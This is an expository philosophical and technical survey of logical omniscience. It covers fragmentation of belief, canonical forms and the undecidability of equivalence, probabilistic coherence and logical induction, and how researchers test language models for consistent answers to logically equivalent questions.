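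Lewis's Princeton example has a similar problem, according to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*. One of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east to west and that the railway was parallel to it. Since fragments are closed under entailment, it also contained the belief that the railway did not run north to south. Lewis should then have been disposed to act on that belief in some situation, for example by denying that the railway ran north to south. But he may never have been disposed to do so, since a person can act on each of two beliefs without ever acting on what follows from them together.

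### When a table is only a list

Egan worries that an access table may redescribe an agent's behaviour without explaining it. A theorist can find some pairing of conditions and probability functions to fit anything an agent does. If the crossword solver fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday, we can give her one row for Mondays and one for Tuesdays.

Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be narrow enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough for the table to describe those dispositions systematically. If one row of Jack's table covers every case in which someone gives him a name and asks for an apartment, and another covers every case in which someone gives him an apartment and asks for a name, the table predicts how he will do with neighbours we haven't asked him about, and that prediction could turn out to be false. A table with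 a separate row for each neighbour would fit the same answers but wouldn't predict how he will do with the others.

Elga and Rayo leave the mechanism behind a table unspecified so that the same kind of table could describe creatures with very different minds. This makes it hard to use the mechanism to decide which rows are legitimate. It also limits the criticisms that the theory supports. Egan imagines that he forgets a promise to collect his children from school and keeps working on his comments. Working maximizes expected utility relative to the information he has in mind, so the fragmented choice rule permits it. But he should have had the promise in mind, and the rule provides no way to count forgetting it as a mistake.

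### Combining three facts but not eight

Schwarz thinks that fragmentation is more promising than impossible worlds, because it at least treats the problem as one of access. But he objects that it still doesn't fit the way people fail. A chess player who overlooks a mate can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. The model implies that he sees the mate if the facts are all in one fragment, and that he can't combine even two of them if each is in a separate fragment.

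A defender could use overlapping fragments, one for each group of three facts. The table would then need 56 rows for eight facts and 1,140 for twenty. It would describe the player correctly, but the sentence "he can combine any three facts" describes the same ability better, and it refers to a limit on processing rather than a division among beliefs. Schwarz's objection therefore leads back to Egan's worry, because a table can fit this kind of failure only if the theorist adds a row for everything the player can do.

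*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a simple machine with a limit of this kind. The machine receives two formulas and has a fixed amount of time to transform the first into the second by a rule of inference. If it succeeds, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops without an answer. It may have enough time to get from s₁ to s₂, or from s₂ to s₃, but not from s₁ to s₃. In that case it reports both of the obvious entailments but not the longer one, even though it uses the same rule throughout and isn't divided into fragments.

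Stalnaker allowed for failures of this sort. He describes a machine with two components, each of which registers whether a different whole number is odd or even. Neither component can report whether the sum is even, because that requires combining their results, so the machine's information is fragmented in this case. The machine also can't report whether either number is prime, but there a single component holds all the information needed, and the machine lacks a part that would do the calculation.

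This kind of explanation is incomplete as a theory of belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives no general rule for deciding what a system believes from what it can access, and it leaves the description of human reasoning to psychology. Reasoning is easier to describe in a machine whose design we know. The formula machine fails to report that s₁ entails s₃ because it runs out of time. With a longer time limit, it would report the entailment without learning a new rule or fact.

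## Whether a computer can treat all equivalent sentences alike

A program can have logical invariance by design. It converts every input to a canonical form, a standard representation that all equivalent formulas share, and bases its answer only on that form. This is always possible in propositional logic, although sometimes slow, but impossible in richer languages.

### Tables and diagrams

The simplest canonical form is a truth table. Let F be (x1∨x2)∧x3 and let G be the equivalent formula (x1∧x3)∨(x2∧x3):

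| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1∨x2 | F | x1∧x3 | x2∧x3 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If formulas F and G are logically equivalent, their final truth-table columns match, so a program that keeps only that column gives both formulas the same answer. But a truth table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion for 30 variables.

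A reduced ordered binary decision diagram often holds the same information in much less space. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, use F to illustrate these diagrams, which they go on to use in training a language model. To build one, we fix an order for the variables and branch on each in turn. If x1 is 0, F reduces to x2∧x3. If x1 is 1, F reduces to x3, whatever x2 is, so this branch skips x2. In x2∧x3, setting x2 to 0 gives 0 and setting it to 1 leaves x3. Both branches that end in x3 share one node, which leaves three nodes in all:

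| Node | If the variable is 0 | If the variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | go to x2 | go to x3 |
| x2 | output 0 | go to x3 |
| x3 | output 0 | output 1 |

Starting from G gives the same result. If x1 is 0, the first half of G is false and x2∧x3 remains. If x1 is 1, G becomes x3∨(x2∧x3), which equals x3 for either value of x2, so this branch also skips x2. Liu and colleagues explain that equivalent formulas over the same variables always have the same diagram if the order of the variables is fixed.

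The method merges the two sentences in each of the five test pairs used earlier to compare theories of belief. In p∧(q∨¬q), for example, both values of q lead to the same node, so the method removes q and leaves only the diagram for p.

### The cost of a canonical form

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. For the formula (x1∧y1)∨(x2∧y2)∨…∨(x10∧y10), the diagram has 20 nodes if the order keeps each pair together, but 2,046 if all the x's come before all the y's, because it then needs a separate path for every combination of x's. A program could look for a good order for each formula, but if its choice depended on the wording, two equivalent formulas might get different orders and therefore different diagrams. For some functions, such as the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers, the diagram grows exponentially whatever the order.

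No known method for checking equivalence avoids exponential growth in running time in all cases. Halpern and Pucella note that deciding whether a propositional formula is a logical truth is coNP-complete. Deciding equivalence is just as hard, because φ is a logical truth exactly when it is equivalent to p∨¬p, and φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when "φ if and only if ψ" is a logical truth. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. For equivalence, the evidence is a row of the truth table where the formulas differ. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, since a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

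Some of the hard cases look easy to people. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, by which 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. We can write this as a propositional formula with a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. This formula is a logical truth and so equivalent to p∨¬p, but large classes of algorithms take exponential time to prove formulas of this kind. A program with a rule for counting could do much better, so the example shows a weakness of particular methods.

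A canonical form also gives different results for any two formulas that aren't equivalent, which is more than invariance requires. Invariance requires only that equivalent formulas get the same answer. A program that reports a formula's value when every variable is 0 meets this requirement quickly, because equivalent formulas have the same value for every assignment of their variables. It even answers "true" to every logical truth and "false" to every contradiction. But it ignores all other assignments, so it can give the same answer to formulas that aren't equivalent.

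### Quantifiers and finite models

First-order logic adds relations and words like "everyone" and "someone". The Open Logic Project's *Theories and Computability* shows that if the language includes even one two-place relation, such as "knows", no program can decide which sentences are logical truths. No program can decide equivalence either, because a sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is equivalent to a known logical truth. A program also can't compute a canonical form for every sentence, because comparing the forms of two sentences would decide whether they are equivalent.

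A program can still treat equivalent sentences alike. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben both know Ben, and neither knows Anna. For any sentence about who knows whom, a program can check whether it is true of these two people by going through the finitely many cases. It answers "no" to "Someone knows everyone" and "yes" to "Everyone knows someone". Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same models, so the program always gives them the same answer.

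In 2008, Igor Carboni Oliveira and Walter Carnielli published a proof that every non-trivial property of first-order theories is undecidable, but they overlooked this kind of program. They modelled the claim on Rice's theorem, which states that every non-trivial property of what computer programs compute is undecidable. Their *Erratum to "The Ricean Objection"* (2009) reports that Stewart Shapiro found a flaw in the proof and that Hirofumi Yoshikawa supplied a counterexample. A program can decide whether a sentence follows from the statement that only one thing exists, and it gives equivalent sentences the same verdict.

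### The limit for arithmetic

The claim is correct for arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is a weak theory of the natural numbers with eight axioms. A sentence is provable if it follows from these axioms and refutable if its negation does. Two sentences φ and ψ are provably equivalent if "φ if and only if ψ" is provable. Suppose that a computable function f gives provably equivalent sentences the same value, and that f(α) ≠ f(β) for some sentences α and β. For any sentence φ, let h(φ) be (φ∧α)∨(¬φ∧β).

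1. If φ is provable, h(φ) is provably equivalent to α, so f(h(φ)) = f(α).
2. If φ is refutable, h(φ) is provably equivalent to β, so f(h(φ)) = f(β), which differs from f(α).
3. Let C be the set of sentences φ for which f(h(φ)) = f(α). A program can decide what is in C, which contains every provable sentence and no refutable one.

But no computable set separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones in this way, so α and β can't exist, and f must be constant. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, credits this inseparability theorem to the logician Raymond Smullyan (1958).

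The Open Logic Project gives a short proof of the inseparability theorem for Q. Let C be any computable set of sentences. The proof gives each formula with one free variable a code number, and lets D(n) hold when n is the code of a formula θ and the sentence θ(n) is not in C. Since C is computable, so is D. Q is strong enough to settle every computable property case by case, so there is a formula δ such that δ(n) is provable when D(n) holds and refutable when it doesn't. Let d be the code of δ. If δ(d) is in C, then D(d) doesn't hold, so C contains a refutable sentence. If δ(d) isn't in C, then D(d) holds, so C leaves out a provable sentence. Either way, C fails to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

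This argument also shows how to find an error in any program whose answers aren't all the same. If δ(d) is provable, then h(δ(d)) is provably equivalent to α but gets a different answer from α. If δ(d) is refutable, then h(δ(d)) is provably equivalent to β but gets the same answer as α, not β. Correcting the program's answer for that pair produces a new program that gives different answers to some other equivalent pair.

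Oliveira and Carnielli published a form of this result in an erratum, which states that every non-trivial property on Q is undecidable. A property here is a set of sentences that contains both or neither of any two provably equivalent ones. They cite Bernardi (1981), who proved in *On the relation provable equivalence and on partitions in effectively inseparable sets* that no computable set separates the sentences provably equivalent to α from those provably equivalent to β, unless α and β are themselves provably equivalent. Sorbi (2021), in *Effective inseparability and its applications*, states the inseparability theorem for every consistent theory that extends Q and whose theorems a program can list, so the proof that f is constant works for these theories too.

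Yoshikawa and Yokoyama (2011), in *Rice の定理のアナロジーについて* ("On an analogue of Rice's theorem"), show that every non-trivial property in a consistent theory is undecidable if and only if the theory has no decidable consistent extension. One direction is simple. If a theory has such an extension, a program can check whether a sentence is provable in that extension, and equivalent sentences get the same result. The Anna and Ben program works this way, because the sentences true of those two people form a decidable extension of pure logic.

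The limit also affects programs that only have to respect logical equivalence. Let A be the conjunction of Q's axioms. If φ and ψ are provably equivalent in Q, then A∧φ and A∧ψ are logically equivalent. By the same limit, a program that treats logically equivalent sentences alike must give the same answer to every sentence of the form A∧φ. These include "A and 0 = 1", which is a contradiction, and "A and 0 = 0", which is equivalent to A, so the program can't distinguish the axioms of arithmetic from a contradiction. The Anna and Ben program has this defect for any finite model, since the axioms require infinitely many numbers.

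The same argument applies to the Axiom of Choice if we attach enough axioms of ZF to define arithmetic and those axioms are consistent. A program that treats all equivalent sentences alike gives Choice and the Well-Ordering Theorem the same answer, but it also gives that answer to the negation of Choice.

### What a program can still do

A program can treat equivalent sentences alike if its outputs are also sentences and need only be equivalent, not identical. Putting "not" in front of every sentence is a trivial example. *Extensional Independence* (Kurahashi and Visser, 2025) describes a more surprising example for Peano arithmetic, due to Shavrukov and Visser. Given any sentence φ consistent with that theory, their function outputs a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted once φ is added as an axiom, and provably equivalent inputs give provably equivalent outputs. But the limit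 applies again if those outputs have to be turned into a "yes" or "no".

The limit also applies only to programs that always stop. Imamura mentions a procedure that searches for a proof and a refutation of a sentence at the same time, answers when it finds one, and otherwise runs forever. In the long run, it treats provably equivalent sentences alike, but after an hour it may have answered "yes" to one and not yet answered the other.

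Allowing the answer "I don't know" doesn't help, because it is just another value of f, and an invariant program that gives it once must give it for every sentence. Without assuming invariance, Imamura proves that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others.

A realistic agent therefore has to compromise. It can restrict its language, for example to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. That theory is decidable, but the Open Logic Project describes its decision procedure as computationally infeasible. The agent can also ignore distinctions, as the finite-model program does. Or it can use a richer language and accept errors on some pairs of sentences, perhaps revising its answers as it finds proofs, as in logical induction.

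Some of these errors are easy to avoid. A program can quickly rewrite conditionals as disjunctions, delete double negations and put the parts of each conjunction or disjunction in alphabetical order. This makes the two sentences identical in the reordering, double-negation and contraposition pairs, but not in the added-tautology or case-split pairs. The topic theory also treats the sentences as equivalent in only the first three pairs, though for a different reason.

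### Measuring knowledge by the cost of an answer

If some equivalences take a lot of computation to find, an account of knowledge could consider how much is needed. Aaronson proposes that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. In Stalnaker's example of 1591, we can check the factors by multiplying them, which is fast for any number, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding factors on an ordinary computer. Similarly, it is easy to check whether a given row of a truth table distinguishes two formulas, but it can be hard to find such a row.

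An agent that believes whatever follows from its beliefs by an obvious step is logically omniscient. Aaronson argues that an agent's abilities can follow similarly simple rules without letting it compute everything. He cites axioms that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965, which start from simple functions such as addition and multiplication. They allow an agent to apply one efficient function to the output of another and to repeat a step a limited number of times. These rules produce exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. They exclude exponentiation, because writing out the result can take exponentially many digits.

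Aaronson raises several objections himself, including that an agent that can compute everything in this class would seem to have no efficient methods left to learn. He replies that an agent may be able to run a method without knowing the method, or without knowing what it computes. He admits that this requires a further account of how agents know about methods, but claims some progress, since an agent may fail to factor a large number because no fast method exists.

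It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for people if they treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but easy if they notice the final 0. Aaronson concludes that the agent must know a fast method for some family and recognize that the question belongs to it. But this recognition can depend on phrasing. If we write the same number as 2 × 216,075, the answer is obvious because we can already see two factors. The amount of computation can therefore explain why equivalent questions differ in difficulty only once we know which method each phrasing brings to mind.

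Another objection is that polynomial time concerns how the number of steps grows as questions get larger, while people face particular questions. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so the task counts as efficient under the theory. Aaronson regards this as the standard objection to complexity arguments, not a special problem for his account of knowledge. Still, explaining why a player misses a mate in two requires counting the steps of a particular method on a particular board. Computational difficulty also doesn't explain the case of William III, because more time to compute would not have given him the concept of nuclear war.

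## Probabilities for agents that have not finished reasoning

A program that hasn't had time to prove or refute a sentence can still give it a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the more familiar uncertainty about facts we haven't observed, using the example of a computer whose output we can't predict. The output may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, so we have to look at the coin to find out. Or we may know exactly what the program does, for example that it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Then we are unsure only because we haven't done the calculation, and we can find the answer by reasoning alone.

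An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability cannot be uncertain about what follows from its assumptions. The laws require equal credences in equivalent sentences, and they also fix the probability of every theorem, because a sentence is never more probable than what it entails. Suppose an agent takes the axioms of arithmetic for granted, and let φ be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms and must have probability 1, just like 1+1=2; if φ is false, it must have probability 0. The laws therefore rule out 1/10, the probability a sensible person would give before calculating.

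### A sure loss from unequal prices

The traditional argument for obeying these laws is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and an agent's credence in the sentence is the price in dollars at which it will buy or sell the ticket. The agent has credence 0.60 in φ and 0.40 in ψ, unaware that they are equivalent. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on φ for $0.60 and buys a ticket on ψ from the agent for $0.40, which leaves the agent $0.20 down before either ticket pays.

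| φ | ψ | Agent collects on φ | Agent pays out on ψ | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| false | false | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| true | false | $1 | $0 | +$0.80 |
| false | true | $0 | $1 | −$1.20 |

Only the outcomes in the first two rows are possible, because φ and ψ are equivalent, so the agent is certain to lose $0.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

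The agent accepts the bets because it hasn't ruled out the last two rows. The expected value of the deal by the agent's own credences is 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 0, so the deal looks fair. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with the objection that the bookmaker has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. A bookmaker who already knew the result of a horse race could also take money from an ordinary bettor, and nobody would conclude that the bettor was irrational.

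A defender of the argument can say that the bookmaker who knows the equivalence, unlike the other, has no extra information about the world, and that the agent could have found the same bets by thinking. But the agent might not exist long enough to do that thinking, so the argument doesn't show that the agent's prices were irrational before it found the equivalence.

A newer argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. It measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances of the credences from the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. The agent's credences of 0.6 in φ and 0.4 in ψ score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if both sentences are true, and 0.52 again if both are false. Credences of 0.50 in each would score 0.50 in either case, so they are certain to be more accurate. Dogramaci replies that accuracy and rationality differ. Someone who has seen no proof of a theorem would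 be more accurate if he were certain of it, but he wouldn't be more rational. The comparison also holds only if φ and ψ are equivalent. The agent can't yet rule out that φ is true and ψ false, in which case the original credences would score 0.32 and the equal ones 0.50.

### Laws that apply only to known logic

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker version of the laws of probability. As Dogramaci describes it, an agent must be certain of a logical truth only when it knows it to be a logical truth, and must add the probabilities of two alternatives only when it knows they exclude each other. An agent that doesn't know that φ and ψ are equivalent may therefore assign them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

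Dogramaci defends an amended version of this proposal. His requirements depend on what a person is in a position to know, since otherwise she could escape a requirement by refusing to believe the proof in front of her. They apply only to sentences that she is considering or ought to consider. He also adds rules about reasoning over time. If she can know that φ isn't true without ψ, but is less confident of ψ than of φ, she must use that knowledge to raise her credence in ψ or lower her credence in φ until ψ's is at least as high. If she can also know that ψ isn't true without φ, the two credences must end up equal. The rules don't determine their shared value, so an agent that started at 0.60 and 0.40 could settle on either number or one in between.

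Many philosophers accept that ordinary people fall short of logical omniscience but think that a perfectly rational person would not. David Christensen gives the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one. Yet she isn't confident that she is in danger. This is a failure of rationality, and Christensen argues that someone who avoided all such failures would, in the limit, be logically omniscient. Dogramaci thinks this argument generalizes too quickly. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but she may have no reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem, and in that case rationality doesn't require her to believe it.

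Christensen also compares perfect rationality with perfect chess, which no human can play. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move, whereas a believer can often avoid forming an opinion. That answer is less useful to an agent that has to quote a price for both φ and ψ today. Such an agent is clearly interested in both sentences, so its only excuse for unequal prices is that it isn't in a position to know that they are equivalent.

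Robbie Williams ties the laws to what an agent regards as possible instead of what it knows. If an agent thinks that φ might be true without ψ, it may give them different credences, much as in the theories that use impossible worlds. Dogramaci objects that nobody could break such laws. Suppose a student follows a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent, is certain of all its premises, and still gives φ a credence of 0.60 and ψ a credence of 0.40. He breaks no law as long as he thinks that one might be true without the other. Williams has suggested that someone who accepts a particular logic might regard as possible only what that logic allows. But then anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic must be confident of all their consequences, which is the original problem.

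Daniel Garber kept more of the standard theory. In 1983 he treated "φ entails ψ" as an extra sentence with a probability of its own, and required that an agent give no probability to its being true together with φ but without ψ. This limits how far apart two credences can be. Let E be the claim that φ and ψ entail each other. Cases where φ and ψ differ in truth value can have a positive probability only if E is false in them, so:

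|P(φ) − P(ψ)| ≤ 1 − P(E)

The agent with prices of 0.60 and 0.40 can be at most 80 percent confident that the sentences are equivalent. For the mathematician who gives the Axiom of Choice 0.99 and the Well-Ordering Theorem 0.95, the limit is 96 percent. A proof of the equivalence raises this confidence, P(E), towards 1 and forces the two credences together. This describes well how a proof changes someone's opinions, and Garber needed it for a problem about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it became evidence for general relativity when he showed that his theory accounted for it.

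Garber's agents still know all of propositional logic, so they must give Elga and Rayo's long sentence about the weather a probability of 0 as soon as they read it. Haim Gaifman relaxed this requirement too in 2004. He assigned probabilities only to a limited set of sentences and required those probabilities to respect only the deductions the agent can make.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws of probability until a proof is found leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Suppose an agent has seen a hundred pairs of sentences of a certain form, and the sentences in every pair turned out to be equivalent. Hacking's rules still allow it to assign a probability of 0.99 to one sentence in the next pair and 0.01 to the other.

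### A market in sentences

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, fills this gap by weakening the betting argument. A bookmaker may win some money from a reasonable agent, but no efficient method of betting may win money from it without limit. The definition has several parts:

1. On each day n, the agent posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ in some formal language. A ticket on φ is worth $1 if φ is true.
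2. A separate process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. A trader sees the day's prices and all earlier ones, and buys and sells tickets at the day's prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.
4. A scenario is a way of assigning "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem published so far. Some scenarios are impossible, and later theorems rule them out.
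5. A trader exploits the market if the value of its cash and tickets, taken over all days and all the scenarios still open on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Prices that no efficient trader exploits satisfy the logical induction criterion, and an agent that posts such prices is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys and sells only φ and ¬¬φ. Its strategy uses only their prices, so it needs no information about the truth or meaning of φ. If the prices differ by δ, it buys δ tickets on the cheaper sentence and sells δ tickets on the more expensive one. At prices of 0.60 for φ and 0.40 for ¬¬φ, it sells 0.2 tickets on φ for $0.12 and buys 0.2 tickets on ¬¬φ for $0.08. The tickets cancel out whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps $0.04. If the gap stayed at 0.20, it would make $0.04 every day forever, and the prices would fail the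 criterion.

When sentences are harder to evaluate, a trader may have to wait for its profit. Suppose the agent always prices "1+1=2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, all these tickets are worthless in some scenarios. Once it appears, every ticket is worth $1, and the trader gains $0.50 a day from then on. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses were limited to what it had spent before that day, while its gains have no limit.

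Traders' orders must also change continuously with prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 0.50" whenever its price was below 0.50 and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can generate prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, caps the losses of each, and combines them into one large trader that gives less weight to those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any scenario, which keeps its total gain below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

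### What happens to equivalent sentences

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If the price of φ kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits also obey the laws of probability, so provably equivalent sentences have the same limit. If φ and ψ were provably equivalent but had limits of 0.60 and 0.40, a trader could wait until the equivalence followed from the published theorems and the prices had almost stopped moving. Then it could sell a ticket on φ and buy one on ψ every day, gaining about $0.20 each time without risk.

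Provable equivalence here is relative to the theory whose theorems the process outputs. If that theory is ZF, a logical inductor's probabilities for the Axiom of Choice and the Well-Ordering Theorem converge to the same value, without adding the background axioms to either statement. If ZF is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes Choice, so this value is strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor's probabilities approach 1 only for provable sentences and 0 only for refutable ones.

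This is consistent with the result that a program which treats all provably equivalent sentences of arithmetic alike must give every sentence the same answer. That result doesn't apply to the final prices, because no program can compute them. A program can compute the prices for any particular day, so on any day when the prices aren't all identical, some pair of provably equivalent sentences has two different prices.

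Agreement in the limit is not much of an achievement by itself. A program could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when a proof appeared, and provably equivalent sentences would eventually have the same price. The more interesting guarantee is about patterns. Take an endless sequence of pairs, (φ₁, ψ₁), (φ₂, ψ₂) and so on, in which the sentences of each pair are provably equivalent and a program can write down the nth pair in a time polynomial in n. Then:

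Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(ψₙ) → 0 as n increases

This follows from a general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues about combinations of tickets. If the combinations in an efficiently generated sequence all have the same value in every scenario consistent with the whole theory, and their sizes are bounded, their prices approach that value. A ticket on φₙ minus a ticket on ψₙ is worth 0 in every such scenario, so its price approaches 0.

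For example, suppose programs A and B each take a whole number and print a digit. They print the same digit for every number, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to check a given number is to run both programs. Let φₙ be "A prints 7 for the number n" and ψₙ be "B prints 7 for the number n". These sentences are easy to write down even if the programs take a very long time to run. Suppose the proof that φₙ and ψₙ are equivalent appears on day 2ⁿ. The prices might develop like this, though the numbers are invented:

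| Pair n | Price of φₙ on day n | Price of ψₙ on day n | Gap | Day the proof appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The gap shrinks toward zero along the sequence even though the proofs arrive with longer and longer delays. Otherwise, it would exceed some fixed amount, say $0.05, infinitely often. A trader could wait for such a pair, buy the cheaper ticket and sell the more expensive one. It would have to hold both positions until the proof appeared, because before then there are scenarios where the two sentences differ in truth value and it loses money. It could then repeat the trade with a new pair. It would gain at least $0.05 each time and never have more than one pair of tickets at risk, so it would exploit the market.

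The prices in the table also approach 0.10, which is a separate guarantee. It holds for the price of φₙ on day n if the digits look random to every efficient method and one in ten is a 7. At that point the agent treats φₙ and ψₙ as matching while having almost no idea whether either is true. Its prices for a given pair may still change a lot when the programs finish running, but another theorem ensures that, for pairs far enough along the sequence, the gap between the two prices stays small on every day after day n.

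This answers the question that Hacking's rules left open. An agent that meets one equivalent pair after another can't keep assigning probability 0.99 to one proposition in each new pair and 0.01 to the other forever, even if it never sees a proof of their equivalence in time.

### No deadline for agreement

The guarantees don't cover any particular pair on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. We could also set the price of φ to 1 and the price of ψ to 0 for the first million days, even if a proof that they are equivalent appeared on day 2. In the table, only 19 pairs have been settled by day 1,000,000, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the gap is as small as 0.01 by then.

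No program can calculate a deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable. We would search for a proof while checking whether the price was at or below any level after the deadline for that level. This would eventually happen for an unprovable sentence, because its price approaches something less than 1. But no program can decide provability in a theory that includes enough arithmetic. The same holds for the gap between the prices of equivalent sentences, since a sentence is provable exactly when it is provably equivalent to "0 = 0".

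The bookmaker in the betting argument can therefore still take $0.20 from a logical inductor, and she can do so several times if she recognizes an equivalence before the agent's prices reflect it. However, she can't keep winning forever with an efficient strategy and a limited amount at risk. This protection is much weaker than the original argument required, but a computable agent can have it.

The logical induction algorithm still isn't practical. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". They give no figure, because the running time depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one set after another until it reaches a set that works. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that take at most quadratic time, would speed it up, but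 the prices would then reflect fewer patterns. An agent also can't make the algorithm work on particular sentences first, even if it has to bet on Choice and the Well-Ordering Theorem tomorrow.

The theory also explains little about how an agent changes its opinions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the same theory, that the mechanism by which their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". Dogramaci's rules are more informative because they describe a person who notices an equivalence and changes her credences as a result. The algorithm only searches for prices that leave its traders with little to gain.

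A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Any finite record of prices, however erratic, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's history, so no such record can show that an agent fails the criterion. To learn how an existing system treats equivalent sentences, researchers have to measure the gaps between its answers directly, as they do when they check a language model's forecasts for consistency.

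## How language models answer logically equivalent questions

To test logical invariance, researchers start with a question whose answer they know. They rewrite it by a fixed rule that should either preserve the answer or reverse it, put each version to a language model separately, and compare the replies. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) includes a question that gives the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. One rewritten version replaces the conditional with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and keeps the rest. Another asks whether the ground is not wet, which should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

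Language models write a reply one fragment of text at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely fragment. At higher temperatures it may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers also repeat the identical question to get a baseline for how often answers change by chance. If a model changes 25% of its answers when researchers rewrite the questions and 5% when they repeat them, the rewriting accounts for only about 20 percentage points.

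When a model gives probabilities, researchers can compare its credences in two equivalent statements. In the tests below, the model gives a verdict such as "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", so researchers count changed answers instead.

### Accuracy and invariance

A model's accuracy limits how often it can contradict itself, but doesn't determine how often it does. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and 90 of their 100 logically equivalent rewritings. It gives conflicting answers to none of the pairs if it gets the same ten wrong both times, and to 20 pairs if it gets a different ten wrong. A model that answers "yes" to everything always gives equivalent questions the same answer, but its accuracy is 50% if half the correct answers are "no".

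Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep accuracy and invariance apart by sorting pairs of answers. Let R be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, D the share in which both are wrong, and U the share in which exactly one is right. Then:

- R + D + U = 1
- accuracy, averaged over the two versions, is R + U/2
- invariance is R + D

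Their questions are about people standing in a line. Each question gives the model a shuffled list of statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The rewritten version rewords some of these statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the list again. The lines contain from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions at each of nine lengths.

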